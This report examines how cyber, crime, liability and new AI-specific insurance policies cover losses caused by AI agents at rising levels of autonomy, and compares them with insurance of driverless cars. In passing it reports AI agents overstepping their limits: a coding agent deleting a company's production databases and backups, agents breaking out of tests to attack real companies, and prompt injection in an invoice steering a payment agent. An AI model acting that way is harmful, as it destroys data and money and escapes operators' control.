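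Other writers combine the three meanings. In Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script*, a British insurance lawyer expects companies that govern autonomous systems poorly to face restricted cover, exclusions or much higher premiums. Fenwick, an American law firm, warns that insurers can also narrow cover by interpreting existing limitations more strictly, without adding an exclusion. The customer may learn of the change only after making a claim.

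### The premises

The argument about existing policies has three premises:

1. An insurer pays only if the event that triggers the policy has occurred.
2. The triggers in existing policies require an intruder or a human mistake.
3. As systems become more autonomous, more of their losses involve neither.

If all three are true, existing policies cover a smaller share of losses as autonomy rises. Some writers add that these losses meet the conditions of insurability less well. That would give insurers a reason to refuse the risk or charge more for it.

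In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The deletion also removed the backups, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. According to Infosecurity Magazine, nobody had broken in, and the agent had used an access token with too many permissions. The magazine gives this as an example of a loss that cyber insurance wording might not cover, but does not say that an insurer refused a claim.

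The share of losses that insurance covers can fall even if the insurer pays as much as before. Suppose intruders cost the company $100,000 a year at every step. Its cyber policy covers all of that but none of the agent's own mistakes, which cost $25,000 a year at step 3 and $250,000 at step 5, as in the earlier example. The policy then covers 80% of the company's losses at step 3 and 29% at step 5.

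### One $400,000 payment at each step

Suppose a thief poses as a supplier and emails a forged invoice with new bank details, and $400,000 goes to the thief.

At steps 1 and 2, the clerk sends the money after the agent reports that the invoice matches an order. This is ordinary social engineering, in which a criminal tricks a person instead of breaking into a computer. Companies can buy cover for it, but the limit is often low. Lowenstein Sandler's *AI, Deepfakes and Coverage Drift* (2025) warns that many companies with millions of dollars of cyber cover discover after a loss that only a fraction of it applies to social engineering.

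A company without that cover has to rely on older wording, and courts have often sided with the insurer. Property Insurance Coverage Law, a legal blog, describes a trend among American courts of applying the voluntary parting exclusion when a criminal tricks an employee into sending money. This exclusion rules out cover for property that someone handed over willingly, even if they were deceived. In a case summarised by Troutman Pepper (2021), hackers pasted officers' signatures onto wire-transfer forms and sent them to the bank. The court denied cover because the policy applied only to cheques and similar financial instruments.

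At step 3 the agent sends the money, but only after the thief has deceived the clerk into approving it. The answer is probably the same as at steps 1 and 2.

At step 4 the agent can't pay $400,000 at once, because its ceiling is $5,000. It passes the invoice to the clerk, and if the clerk approves it, the case is much like step 3. But if a clerk has already been tricked into updating the supplier's bank details, the thief could submit 80 invoices for $5,000 each, and the agent, at 40 payments a day, would pay them all in two days.

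The company's recovery would then depend on how the policy counts losses. Suppose the fraud cover has a $50,000 deductible for each loss and a $250,000 limit. If the 80 payments are one loss, the insurer pays $250,000. If they are 80 losses, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. Billions of dollars in insurance payouts once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Policies usually contain aggregation clauses that combine related losses, but Trout and colleagues note that the traditional tests for whether losses are related, such as closeness in time and place, work poorly for digital losses.

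At step 5 the agent accepts the new bank details and pays the full $400,000. The thief has deceived nobody at the company, because nobody looked at the invoice. The social-engineering sections of many policies require a fraudulent instruction from an outsider posing as someone with authority, according to Lion Specialty's *Your crime insurance dishonest act definition requires a human perpetrator*, a broker's newsletter. The thief's email might meet that requirement, but if the policy also requires a deceived employee, the company has to argue that the agent counts as one. The Star reports that a commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to use a special policy instead.

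The absence of a clerk could also help the company, because it is harder to say that someone willingly parted with the money when no person was involved. The insurer might reply that the agent acted for the company. The company could then argue that if the agent's payment counts as the company's own, deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the company. That argument fails if the policy defines an employee as a human being.

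Lowenstein Sandler points out that some insurers also make cover conditional on particular payment checks. If the policy requires an employee to phone the supplier before using new bank details, a company that has removed the clerk may no longer be carrying out the check its cover depends on.

The table applies the same theft to each type of policy. Actual policies vary, so the entries describe typical wording.

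| Policy | Steps 1–3: a person sends or approves the payment | Steps 4–5: the agent pays alone | How settled the answer is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Breach cover doesn't apply because nobody broke in. Fraud cover may | Breach cover still doesn't apply. Fraud cover may require a deceived employee | Breach: fairly clear. Fraud at steps 4–5: arguable |
| Crime | Social-engineering cover applies, often with a low limit. Courts often deny claims without it | Depends on whether a thief can deceive an agent, and whether an agent can part with money voluntarily | Steps 1–3: a clear trend in the courts. Steps 4–5: arguable |
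| Technology errors and omissions | Doesn't cover the company's own loss. May protect the agent's vendor if the company sues it | Same, but the vendor may blame the permissions the company gave the agent | Own loss: fairly clear. Vendor's liability: arguable |
| Professional liability | Doesn't cover the company's own loss. Covers a bookkeeping firm that negligently pays away a client's money | The bookkeeping firm may have to show that the policy covers errors by an agent | Own loss: fairly clear. Client's loss at steps 4–5: arguable |
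| General liability | Doesn't apply, because nobody suffers injury or physical damage | Same | Largely settled |
| Directors' and officers' | Doesn't cover the payment. May cover a claim that managers failed to oversee the system | Same, and poor oversight may be easier to allege | Payment: fairly clear. Oversight claim: arguable |

Cover can depend more on what caused the payment than on the agent's level of autonomy. If a hacker steals the agent's password and sends the money, that is a security breach at any level. Coalition, a cyber insurer, says it covers a security failure whether the attacker used an old script or a generative model.

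The answer is less clear if the thief hides an instruction for the agent in the invoice. Leung and colleagues give this technique, prompt injection, as an example of contested wording, because it may or may not count as unauthorised access to a computer system. Zhu suggests a clause that would stop insurers from excluding such losses solely because nobody entered the network without permission.

Finally, suppose the agent misreads a decimal point and pays a $40,000 invoice as $400,000, with no thief involved. Breach cover wouldn't apply to that mistake at any step, even if the clerk made it at step 1. The errant payment in FinTech Global's article is therefore a poor example of cover shrinking as autonomy rises.

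### Do triggers require an intruder or a human mistake?

The premise about triggers is too broad. According to Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), cyber cover may still apply if an autonomous system causes a recognised event such as a data breach or network interruption. The law firm also cites a report by the reinsurer Munich Re that non-malicious cyber claims, including those from human error and flawed software, are becoming more important. A company in PocketOS's position might therefore have a claim for business interruption if its policy covers system failures as well as attacks.

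Morgan Lewis thinks cover is harder to find when a system works as designed but makes an expensive decision within its authority. Such a loss, in its view, may look more like an operational or professional error than a cyber event. But Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* points out that most technology errors-and-omissions and general liability wording was drafted with a human decision-maker in mind, so it may not clearly extend to a system acting without direct human input when the error occurs.

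But almost every such loss can be traced to a human decision. Someone gave the PocketOS agent its token, and someone chose to let the invoice agent pay without approval. CFC's *What does autonomous AI change for insurance* (2026) says that businesses using AI remain accountable for deploying and managing it safely. Commentary in Insurance Thought Leadership argues that existing cover addresses only fragments of AI losses, but accepts that courts may treat using AI without adequate validation as a breach of professional duty.

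This objection works well for liability insurance. If a bookkeeping firm's agent pays $400,000 of a client's money to a thief, the client can sue the firm for letting the agent pay unsupervised. Professional liability insurance is meant to cover negligent services. The insurer might still argue that the policy covers negligent bookkeeping, not a negligent choice of software, so the firm would be safer with wording that mentions agents. Law Gazette's *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance* reports that Crosby, an AI-based legal business whose lawyers currently review every output, wants professional liability insurance for agents to "do autonomous legal work".

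The objection is much weaker when a company loses its own money. The company can't sue itself for careless supervision, and carelessness alone doesn't trigger breach or fraud cover.

Insurance Thought Leadership describes how an agent can cause a loss while acting within its delegated authority, even when the operator took reasonable precautions. If an outsider sues for negligence, the company may owe nothing, and the insurer may have to pay only defence costs. That isn't a gap in liability cover. If the loss is the company's own, the company bears it unless another policy applies.

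### How much unclear wording helps the policyholder

Courts make insurers prove that an exclusion applies. Under settled rules, they also read exclusions narrowly and interpret ambiguous wording in favour of cover, according to McGuireWoods' *Insurance Claims Deserve Better Than an Algorithm's Opinion* (2026). A policy that doesn't mention AI may therefore cover more than its insurer intended.

These rules help less with a narrow trigger, since a court won't treat wording as ambiguous merely because it is old. If the invoice agent has a valid login but enters a payroll database it was told to avoid, "unauthorised access" could be read either way. But it is hard to argue that access was unauthorised when the agent uses the login as permitted and pays the wrong supplier.

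This is the strongest support the wording gives the argument. As the company widens the agent's permissions, more of the agent's mistakes become authorised. A $400,000 payment exceeds the agent's limits at step 4 but is within its authority at step 5, so it is then harder to describe as unauthorised. The change comes from the agent's authority more than its autonomy, since a company could also widen permissions while keeping every approval.

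Overlapping policies make refusal less likely but don't guarantee payment. Chubb's *AI Risk Manager Guide* notes that one AI incident may trigger cyber, crime and professional policies together. Chubb also says that gaps are rarely explicit, and that disputes are about which policy applies, how to interpret definitions and whether exclusions limit recovery. As an insurer, Chubb has a reason to stress the cover customers already have, just as law firms and brokers have a reason to stress the gaps. Both accounts can be true, because several insurers can each plausibly argue that another should pay.

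Such disputes also happen at low levels of autonomy. In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to persuade an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, to transfer about $25 million. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) suggests that such a claim could involve crime, cyber and social-engineering cover, and a dispute over whether the transfer was voluntary. A person sent the money, so an autonomous agent didn't cause this uncertainty.

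### The six conditions along the scale

Insurers could fill gaps in existing policies with new cover if the risk met the conditions of insurability. Leung and colleagues apply their six conditions to different causes of loss. They rate hallucination and model drift (a gradual decline in performance as circumstances change) as meeting all six, but say dependence on a few model providers does not meet them all.

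Those ratings don't show how insurability changes with autonomy, because a hallucinated price gets the same rating whether the invoice agent puts it in a note at step 1 or pays it at step 5. Applying the conditions to the five steps gives mixed results.

| Condition | What changes from step 1 to step 5 |
| --- | --- |
| Losses happen by chance | Little. A wrong payment is still an accident, although dangerous combinations of permissions make theft easier |
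| The insurer can assess the risk | Could go either way. Logs and tests help, while thin records and frequent model changes make it harder |
| Losses are independent | Worse. Thousands of separate clerks no longer stand between a shared fault and the money |
| The largest loss has a bound | Depends on authority. A total spending limit at step 4 caps direct losses, but step 5 may have no limit |
| The premium works for both sides | Worse for routine errors. In the earlier example, expected losses were $36,250 at step 4 and $250,000 at step 5 |
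| Nobody causes the loss on purpose, and cover doesn't encourage carelessness | Could go either way. The company saves wages by dropping checks, but an insurer can verify a spending limit more easily than a clerk's attention |

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that agentic AI undermines three conditions that insurance needs. First, losses should happen by chance, but a biased hiring tool causes harm partly because of its design. Second, insurers need a long record of losses, but agents are new and change quickly. Third, no company in the pool should be able to change its own risk greatly, but companies using agents can do so through testing, bias checks and human review.

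The point about design holds for a hiring tool that rejects the same group every day, because the harm is almost certain once the tool is in use. It is less convincing for occasional mistakes, because faulty wiring also comes from someone's choices, yet the fire it causes is still an accident from the building owner's point of view.

The shortage of data also affects drafting tools, because they use the same fast-changing models. It helps explain why AI in general is hard to price, but it does less to explain why step 5 should be harder to price than step 3.

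Afroze worries that companies changing their own risk leads to adverse selection, which depends on whether insurers can recognise weak safeguards. Trout and colleagues offer some evidence that insurers can't. Nearly half the underwriters in a Lloyd's market survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the gap is suggestive at best.

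### A logged agent and a hurried person

Greater autonomy doesn't always make a risk harder to assess. An insurer could run the invoice agent on 10,000 old invoices before setting a premium. If the agent got 50 wrong, its true error rate on similar invoices would probably be between 0.37% and 0.66%. Few companies could test a clerk as thoroughly. Xu and colleagues extend this approach by using records of an agent's behaviour, its setting and the customer's exposure to estimate the quantities an insurance contract needs.

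Suppose an employee in a hurry pastes invoices into a personal chatbot account and pays whatever it recommends. The chatbot is only at step 1, but the company may not know about it, and the insurer has no log to examine. Leung and colleagues call this unapproved use shadow AI. They rate it harder to assess than hallucination or model drift, and say it fails the condition about intentional acts because employees choose to misuse the tools. None of the products they reviewed expressly covered it, and several excluded it.

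Testing has limits too. Tests on old invoices don't cover new kinds of fraud, and a model update can make the results out of date. Logs may also not record enough to explain an accident. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes one agent that deleted a user's inbox and another that escalated a dispute with an insurance company. In both cases, it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Li adds that agents can behave differently when given the same task.

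An insurer can estimate how often an agent makes mistakes without knowing why it made each one, just as a motor insurer doesn't need to know what each driver was thinking. The explanation matters more after a loss, when the cause may determine which policy applies. A detailed log can therefore make cover for an agent easier to price and claims easier to settle. An insurer could still price cover for an agent with a poor log from test results, but claims might lead to disputes.

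### What the wording supports

Going by their wording alone, existing policies may fail to pay for some losses. The argument is strongest where fraud cover requires that an employee was deceived, where professional cover requires a human error, or where giving the AI wider permissions authorises an action that was previously forbidden. In the first two cases, cover may drop sharply once no person approves the payment, rather than shrinking a little with each step up in autonomy.

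Rising autonomy doesn't reduce cover for every loss. Breach cover can apply to a stolen password but not to an honest overpayment, whatever the AI's level of autonomy. General liability insurance doesn't cover a purely financial loss, whether a person or an AI made the payment.

Existing policy wording can't show whether insurers now refuse autonomous systems or charge more for them. The conditions of insurability give insurers reasons to do either at step 5, especially if the agent has no spending limit and runs on a model that thousands of other customers also use. Evidence that they do so would have to come from the exclusions they add, the cover they sell and the prices they charge.

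## What insurers now exclude and what they sell

The standard AI exclusions in American business insurance come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts policy wording for insurers to adopt. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional endorsements, or additions to a policy, that exclude losses from generative AI. The wording does not distinguish between levels of autonomy, so it treats an agent that pays bills the same as a program that drafts letters.

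### Exclusions that depend on using AI

The broadest endorsement, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (wrongs such as defamation, or copying someone's work in an advertisement) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

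PropertyCasualty360 (2025), a trade publication, reprints all three. All three define generative AI as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. This definition applies regardless of whether the system can act or whether a person approves its actions.

Suppose the invoice agent wrongly concludes that a supplier forged a bill. At step 1 it drafts an email warning other companies about the supplier, and the clerk sends it. At step 5 the agent sends the email itself. If the supplier sues for defamation, the insurer could argue in both cases that the injury arose out of generative AI. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* gives a similar example, in which a five-person marketing firm uses AI to draft an advertisement and a competitor sues over a trademarked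 slogan. The endorsements don't affect the $400,000 payment to a thief, because general liability insurance didn't cover it at any step.

ISO's definition could even rank systems the wrong way round. A warehouse vehicle that runs on a model trained only to recognise obstacles may fall outside it, although nobody is driving, while a chatbot that suggests wording for a safety notice falls inside. (An insurer might reply that a steering command is a "response".)

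W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability policies. According to the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. Reuters (2025) found Berkley's definition of AI similar to the OECD's. Both cover any system that runs on a machine and works out from its input "how to generate output", so they might include an ordinary statistical model.

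Berkley's exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that someone else made with AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Suppose a bookkeeping firm that uses no AI, and so isn't on the five-step scale, pays a client's money to a thief who made a false invoice with a chatbot. The firm's professional liability insurance might not cover the client's lawsuit.

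Other insurers limit the exclusion to the customer's own use. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that applies to use of generative AI "by the insured". That wording would not apply to the bookkeeping firm, but would still apply to a company whose clerk used a chatbot to draft a letter.

| Exclusion | Policies | What counts as AI | Could it apply at step 1? |
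| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | A trained system that can create content or responses | Yes |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability, for personal and advertising injury only | Same | Yes |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Same | Yes |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, fiduciary | A machine-based system that infers how to generate output | Yes, and possibly where the policyholder uses no AI |

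### How far the exclusions have spread

The best count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. It found 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). Of these, 2,369 were already in force. All but 123 involved types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, and every state except Minnesota had at least one.

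These are records of filings with state regulators, so one insurer that files the same form in 40 states can account for 40 of them. They don't show how many policies contain an exclusion. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, who runs an AI risk company: "Just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented." Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO endorsements at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

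Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a notice from an insurance broker, reports that the exclusion CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. The count may miss many exclusions because it leaves out most of the non-admitted market, where insurers sell specialised cover outside the usual state filing system.

Five large insurers, Liberty Mutual, Great American, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and CNA, filed the most endorsements and exclusions in early 2026, according to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* from Big I, a trade association for insurance agents. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI damage from general liability policies.

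Chubb meanwhile advises customers to treat AI as "a multiplier of existing insured perils". The two positions are compatible, because an insurer can see AI as a new cause of familiar losses and still not want to cover them at a price it set without considering AI.

Insurers haven't distinguished much between levels of autonomy when explaining their exclusions. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* describes insurers' warnings that both chatbots and AI agents could expose them to billions of dollars in claims. Lam argued that underwriters might refuse to insure a customer altogether if they had no exclusion to use.

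Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive AI exclusions could make policies hard to sell because nearly every business uses AI. She expects some insurers to charge more instead.

### Disputes over "arising out of"

Whether a loss is excluded will often depend on how close a connection to AI the exclusion requires. Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. A later claim on the project might be excluded under CG 40 47, because the form requires a connection to AI but sets no minimum share of the work that must be done with it.

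If a balcony collapses after the AI underestimated the steel it needed, the connection is strong, but there is no obvious connection if the AI only estimated the cost of paint. The legal blog Policyholder Pulse quotes wording from Hamilton, another insurer, that applies to claims "in any way involving" generative AI, so under that wording even the paint estimate might matter.

Courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and policyholders have several other arguments against them. According to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*, a policy may still cover an injury that could have happened without AI. An insurer may also have to defend a lawsuit that combines AI-related allegations with others. In the balcony case, the injured person might allege both a bad estimate and careless bolting, and the insurer might have to pay for lawyers despite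 the exclusion.

No leading case had settled these questions when McMullin spoke to Insurance Journal. She expects the first lawsuits to concern directors' and officers' or professional policies. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) also expects new disputes but considers the exclusions a rational response to uncertainty. In his example, a miscalibrated AI inspection system approves an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of similar claims instead of one.

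Autonomy could affect the outcome of these disputes even though the wording doesn't mention it. When the clerk sends the defamatory email at step 1, the company can argue that the clerk's decision caused the injury, but it can't argue this at step 5. If courts require AI to be the main cause, the same exclusion might remove more cover at higher steps. If any causal link is enough, the exclusion would apply at step 1 as well.

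Marsh, a large insurance broker, objects to broad exclusions for a related reason. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's risk business, said that where AI is a new form of an existing risk, AI will be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss.

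Brokers have an interest in selling policies with few gaps, but a company that uses AI in its email, accounting and design software may in fact be unable to show that a loss had nothing to do with AI. Doyle also described claims so far as very limited, so insurers have little evidence on whether they need broad exclusions.

### A map of threats and products

In a more systematic look at the market, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items, using public materials up to May 2026. The items were 14 products or endorsements that explicitly cover AI, six existing lines such as cyber and crime, and six sets of exclusions.

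Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations. For example, they recorded whether Armilla's liability policy covered hallucination, was silent about it, excluded it, or had no public position on it. AI models helped them find sources, but people chose the codes. They discussed disagreements and, if any remained, chose the more conservative code. They found no public position for 969 combinations (67.8%).

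| Public position | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The coders counted a threat as affirmatively covered if an insurer's website named it as covered, even though conditions in the policy might defeat a claim, so these figures do not mean that insurance covers about half of AI losses. Leung and colleagues treat 52.7% as an upper bound and expect that a study of the policies themselves would find substantially less affirmative cover.

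The percentage also depends on which products the researchers included, and every product counts equally, however many customers it has. Four products, from AIUC, Coalition, Armilla and Testudo, account for 137 of the 243 affirmative combinations.

The study may undercount exclusions too. It records the ISO forms as excluding only three threats, against 39 for Berkley's exclusion, because the coders counted only threats that the published wording directly captured. If courts read the ISO forms broadly enough to exclude 39 threats as well, and if the study had recorded no position on the other 36, the affirmative share would fall to 48.9%.

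Leung and colleagues group the threats into four tiers:

1. **Affirmatively insured.** Several products name the threat, as with hallucination, copyright infringement and model drift.
2. **Silent.** Older policies might respond, for example to an attack that runs up a company's AI computing bill.
3. **Actively excluded.** Some insurers remove the threat from their policies, often while others cover it.
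4. **Outside conventional private insurance.** This tier contains the lethal trifecta, AI-washing (misleading investors about a company's AI) and the shared failure of a major model provider.

The last tier contains three different problems. Companies can reduce the trifecta by changing an agent's permissions. AI-washing falls under old exclusions for deliberate misrepresentation. Leung and colleagues consider only the third problem, the failure of a shared model provider, new for insurers. None of the products they studied covers its combined effect on many insurers' customers.

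According to one analysis, insurers are dividing AI risk by peril, the type of event that causes a loss. Munich Re concentrates on model drift; Armilla, Chaucer and Hiscox on hallucination; Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC on intellectual property; and Coalition on deepfakes. If an AI agent that handles invoices invents a price, the company using it would look for hallucination cover whether the agent wrote the price in a note or paid it.

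This is only moderate evidence against sorting by autonomy, because the study didn't compare the same threat at different levels of autonomy. One of its categories, Apollo ibott's cover for autonomous and agentic systems, also depends partly on autonomy. Insurers could specialise by type of loss and still charge more for an agent that needs no approval.

The available cover also doesn't closely match the incidents people report. Seven of the 26 items affirmatively cover model drift, although a companion study found no recorded incidents of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may prefer to cover losses they can measure and limit. Drift may also be underreported, because a gradual decline in performance is less likely to reach the news than a $25 million fraud.

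### Products that cover agents

Several of the affirmative products also cover agents. The table uses the public details in Leung and colleagues' catalogue, which are much less precise than policy wording.

| Product | Losses it is meant to cover | Limit listed | Conditions and structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC | Liability for an agent's hallucinations, intellectual property infringement and data leaks | $50 million | Tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1 |
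| Armilla | Liability for model errors and agent failures | $25 million, raised in January 2026 | Chaucer and Axis Capital provide backing |
| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized businesses | None listed | Lloyd's backing; began underwriting in January 2026 |
| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous and agentic systems | None listed | A Lloyd's syndicate; also insures autonomous vehicles through a programme with Marsh for Uber |
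| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI product's failure to perform as its seller guaranteed | Set for each guarantee | Price rises with volume; the seller reports regularly |

AIUC, Armilla and Testudo are managing general agents, companies that design and sell policies backed by other insurers' money. Their liability policies might protect a bookkeeping firm whose AI agent wrongly paid out $400,000 of a client's money, but would not normally cover a company whose AI agent wrongly paid out the company's own money.

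Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018, instead insures a vendor's guarantee of how well its AI will perform. Suppose a vendor promises that its invoice agent will read 99% of invoices correctly and agrees to compensate customers if it doesn't. If the agent reads only 97% correctly, Munich Re covers what the vendor owes. If the guarantee measures only accuracy, a wrong note at step 1 counts the same as a wrong payment at step 5.

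Armilla, by contrast, treats reduced oversight as part of the risk it insures. Its head of AI policy, Phil Dawson, told TPI Media Group that the whole purpose of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". If existing policies cover agents badly, specialist insurers have an opportunity to sell the missing cover.

So far these products fill only part of the gap left by exclusions. Kenneally told Hinton that specialist cover is usually narrow and that its limits can be low relative to the risk. Cover added to an existing policy can also be small. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Trades Coverage found no standalone replacement for contractors from admitted insurers, which file their policy forms with the state. By contrast, when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability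 policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance.

Demand appears strong. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which over 90% of business leaders said they wanted insurance tailored to risks from advanced AI, and about 60% said they had deliberately slowed adoption because of possible errors. But a manager who wants cover may still decline it at the price offered. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that affirmative products are not yet widely adopted, and suggests that some companies could use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, for losses that other insurers exclude.

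### Cyber policies after the 2026 break-ins

Cyber insurers have mostly not followed general liability insurers in excluding AI. Reuters interviewed executives and analysts after AI agents broke out of tests and attacked real companies, and found that cyber insurers were adding few exclusions and mainly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI.

QBE said that losses from a conventional cyber incident remain covered when AI causes it, and called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley said it was developing new cover because customers want AI included in broad cyber policies. MSIG's American head of cyber said insurers would have to keep reviewing their policy wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself.

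These are statements of intent, and a customer would need to see them in a policy before relying on them. They also leave out the hardest cases. Under QBE's approach, the company would be covered if its invoice agent let malware into the accounts system, whichever step the agent was working on, but might not be if the agent simply paid the wrong supplier.

Reuters also reports that some insurers are discussing targeted exclusions. One would exclude systemic events, in which a single AI model causes losses at many organisations. Another would exclude losses from a costly decision that an agent makes by itself while working as designed, which some insurers may not count as cyber losses. This second exclusion best fits the argument that cover shrinks as autonomy increases, because it would apply mainly at steps 4 and 5.

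### Do any terms vary by autonomy?

None of the public terms described here sets a different premium, deductible or limit for the same agent at step 5 than at step 3. Leung and colleagues similarly find that the prices of public products don't appear to depend on how a company configures its agents, including what it permits them to do.

A few exclusions may depend on the AI's autonomy. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) advises companies to look for new endorsements containing the phrase "autonomous decision-making". Fenwick reports that some insurers are excluding liability for AI decision-making and system behaviour.

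Such an exclusion would divide the scale only into covered and excluded steps. If it removed cover for payments that no person approved, the company would lose cover when it moved its invoice agent from step 3 to step 4. It could restore the cover by having a clerk click "approve" on every payment, even if the clerk caught only 14% of the errors. A company with strict spending limits but no approvals would remain uninsured for its agent's payments.

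Insurers may well consider autonomy in private. Fenwick reports that some have raised premiums or asked more questions about AI. The law firm Lathrop GPM advises companies facing closer scrutiny at renewal to strengthen human oversight and approval. But the usual cyber underwriting questions may reveal little about an agent. Kenneally reviewed 357 reported AI incidents and found that standard cyber controls, such as fixing known software flaws, would not have helped in 329 of them. She told Hinton that those controls can't establish that "an authorized AI-generated decision is accurate, appropriate or within authority".

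A broker could test whether insurers price autonomy by asking several insurers for two quotes each on the same company. In both, the company's AI agent would pay invoices under the same spending limit, but a clerk would approve every payment in one and none in the other. Any difference between an insurer's two quotes would show how much it values the clerk's approval, which published exclusions and product pages don't reveal.

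## Vehicles, ships and medicine: insurance of other autonomous systems

Some motor insurers already charge different prices for the same vehicle depending on whether software is in control, which makes it possible to test how autonomy affects insurance. AI policies don't yet allow this comparison. So far, greater autonomy in vehicles has not necessarily meant less cover. Driverless taxis have liability insurance, and one insurer charges less per mile when software drives than when the car's owner does. There is much less evidence from autonomous ships and AI prescribing, which are at an earlier stage.

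### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches constantly, ready to take over at any moment |
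| 3 | Drives itself in specified conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Nothing (no such car exists yet) |

SAE Level 4 corresponds to step 4, since the car acts alone within set limits. Level 2 has no good match among the five steps. The driver can't approve every steering movement beforehand, so the car acts first and the driver watches and intervenes, as people do at step 5. But SAE puts Level 2 near the bottom of its scale because the driver has to pay attention the whole time.

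The middle levels are awkward because they depend on a person who has little to do. At Level 2, the monotony of supervising tires drivers and many trust the system too much, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over at short notice. Even ten seconds is a short time for a driver who was reading to take over, and a car at 70 miles an hour covers more than 1,000 feet in that time.

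An invoice agent that hands a $9,000 payment to a clerk can usually wait a few hours for a decision. Handovers in a car are more dangerous, and they complicate claims because the insurer may have to establish who was in control at impact. A Level 4 car needs no handover within its permitted conditions, so it may be easier to insure than a Level 3 car. But Level 3 cars are very rare, so there is little claims experience to confirm this.

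### Waymo's claims and crashes

Waymo runs Level 4 taxis. The latest comparison based on insurance claims is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in December 2024 (Waymo, 2024). It counted third-party liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the number of claims.

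| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Claims per million miles | Compared with all human drivers | Compared with drivers of newer cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 9 | 0.36 | 88% lower | 86% lower |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 0.08 | 92% lower | 90% lower |

Both comparison groups were human drivers in the same areas. The newer cars were 2018–2021 models with aids such as automatic emergency braking.

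Based on the percentages, ordinary drivers would have caused about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Two injury claims is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even if Waymo was lucky and would normally have had seven injury claims, that would still be 72% below the human figure.

Waymo had an interest in the result, so independent evidence is useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes for IIHS, which insurers fund, in *Rise of the machines*. They read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Those included 64 crashes involving Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles.

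Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

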